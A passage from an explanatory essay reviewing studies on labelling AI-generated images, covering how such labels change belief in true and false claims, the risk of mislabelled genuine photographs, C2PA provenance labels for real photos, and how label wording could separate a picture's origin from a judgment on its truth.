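*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A person who can't tell true from false scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Combined with participants' general tendency to disbelieve, these scores correspond to:

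Without labels: people believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones

With labels: about 40% of true claims and 25% of false ones

This loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels clearly didn't produce the improvement their supporters might expect. In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), an article for the CISPA research centre, Höltervennhoff comments that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey supports the point about accuracy better than the point about caution. Participants' overall tendency to disbelieve didn't change noticeably, but they doubted posts with AI images more and false claims with human-made images less.

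The overall result depends on the mix of posts. The researchers used equal numbers of all four kinds. They wrote the true captions for AI images themselves because they found too few real examples on fact-checking sites. Labels would help people more on a platform where nearly every AI image accompanied a false claim. As ordinary businesses and newspapers use more AI pictures, a label will become a worse guide to whether a post is true.

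Lawmakers can therefore expect a visible label to show people where content came from and to make some of them doubt that a pictured event took place. They shouldn't expect it to weaken a persuasive argument or reveal that a genuine photograph has a false caption. People may also want to know a picture's origin for other reasons, such as supporting human artists, which participants mentioned in the group discussions. In the survey, 76% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

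### When people dismiss genuine evidence

In the earlier example, the platform never labelled a genuine photograph as AI-made. If it used software with the 5% false positive rate imagined in the previous section, it would label four of the 80 genuine photographs as well as six of the 20 AI-made images, so 40% of the labels would be wrong.

One discussion group worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to doubt the 9/11 attacks or the Holocaust. The survey offers little direct evidence about this risk. People kept relying on labels when some were wrong, but the effect on genuine photographs was too small to distinguish from chance. Each participant saw only four genuine photographs with a wrong label, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

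General suspicion is already a problem, and labels that made people more suspicious of everything could make it worse. The survey's participants rejected more than half of the true claims even without labels, though the instruction to look for false posts probably made them warier than usual. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a review of 67 papers, which found that people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

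Incomplete labelling also helps people who want to discredit real evidence. If a politician is filmed taking a bribe, he can claim that the video is AI-made and that the platform failed to label it. This excuse is plausible if 15% of unlabelled content is AI-made but much weaker if only 2.4% is, so labelling more AI content would help protect genuine recordings as well as expose fake ones.

Another approach is to label genuine photographs. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues) reports a test of this in late 2024 on 6,114 people in the US, Britain and Norway. Participants saw six news previews from two outlets in their own country, one widely trusted and one less trusted. The previews had no provenance label, a logo alone, a short record of the photograph's source and date, or a full record that also included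 its editing history.

The full record raised trust in the outlet by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and the short record raised it by 0.29. The logo alone raised trust by 0.13 overall but had no effect in the US, so people seem to need details as well as a logo. Less trusted outlets, such as The Sun, gained slightly more than trusted ones.

This experiment measured trust, and more trust is an improvement only when the outlet and its picture deserve it. The pictures were real, and most of the stories were about business and finance. The researchers also made up some details they couldn't find and used the same placeholder text for editing histories. People trusted the outlets more anyway, which suggests that a forged record could raise trust just as much. A platform should therefore show such a label only after checking the signature behind it. Even then, the label would confirm only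 that the photograph was genuine, so the old flood photograph with the false caption would pass.

### Wording that keeps the two apart

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels that describe how content was made, such as "AI-generated," from labels that warn of harm, such as "Misleading." In their second round, a label that combined the two messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, no more than the sum of their separate effects.

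Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", which lowered ratings by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Wording may still matter, because the small print under both labels stated that the post contained AI-made media, so the two groups received much of the same information. The researchers also asked participants only whether the event had happened, and a difference might have appeared if they had asked about sharing.

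A label can also mislead people about how much AI contributed. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. Meta replaced its label "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new label avoids implying that AI made the picture, but it is less informative. Describing the actual change, such as "AI removed the background", would be fairer to the photographer and more useful to the reader.

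The clearest solution is to use separate notices for a picture's origin and for false claims. The origin notice beside the newspaper's flood picture could read "AI made this picture. This label is not a judgment on the article." A warning that an event didn't happen would appear only after someone had checked the claim, and would look the same on an AI image and on an old photograph with a false caption. This would take more work, because software can often read a picture's origin from its file, but people usually have to check whether a claim is true.

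None of these experiments tested a label stating that it was not a judgment on truth. A good first test would repeat Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey with an additional group who saw this wording. The wording would succeed if people believed true claims with AI images as often as they did without a label, but still doubted false ones more. It might fail because people scrolling quickly may read only the word "AI". Until someone runs that test, a labelling law should specify what readers must be told and let a regulator change the wording as evidence arrives.
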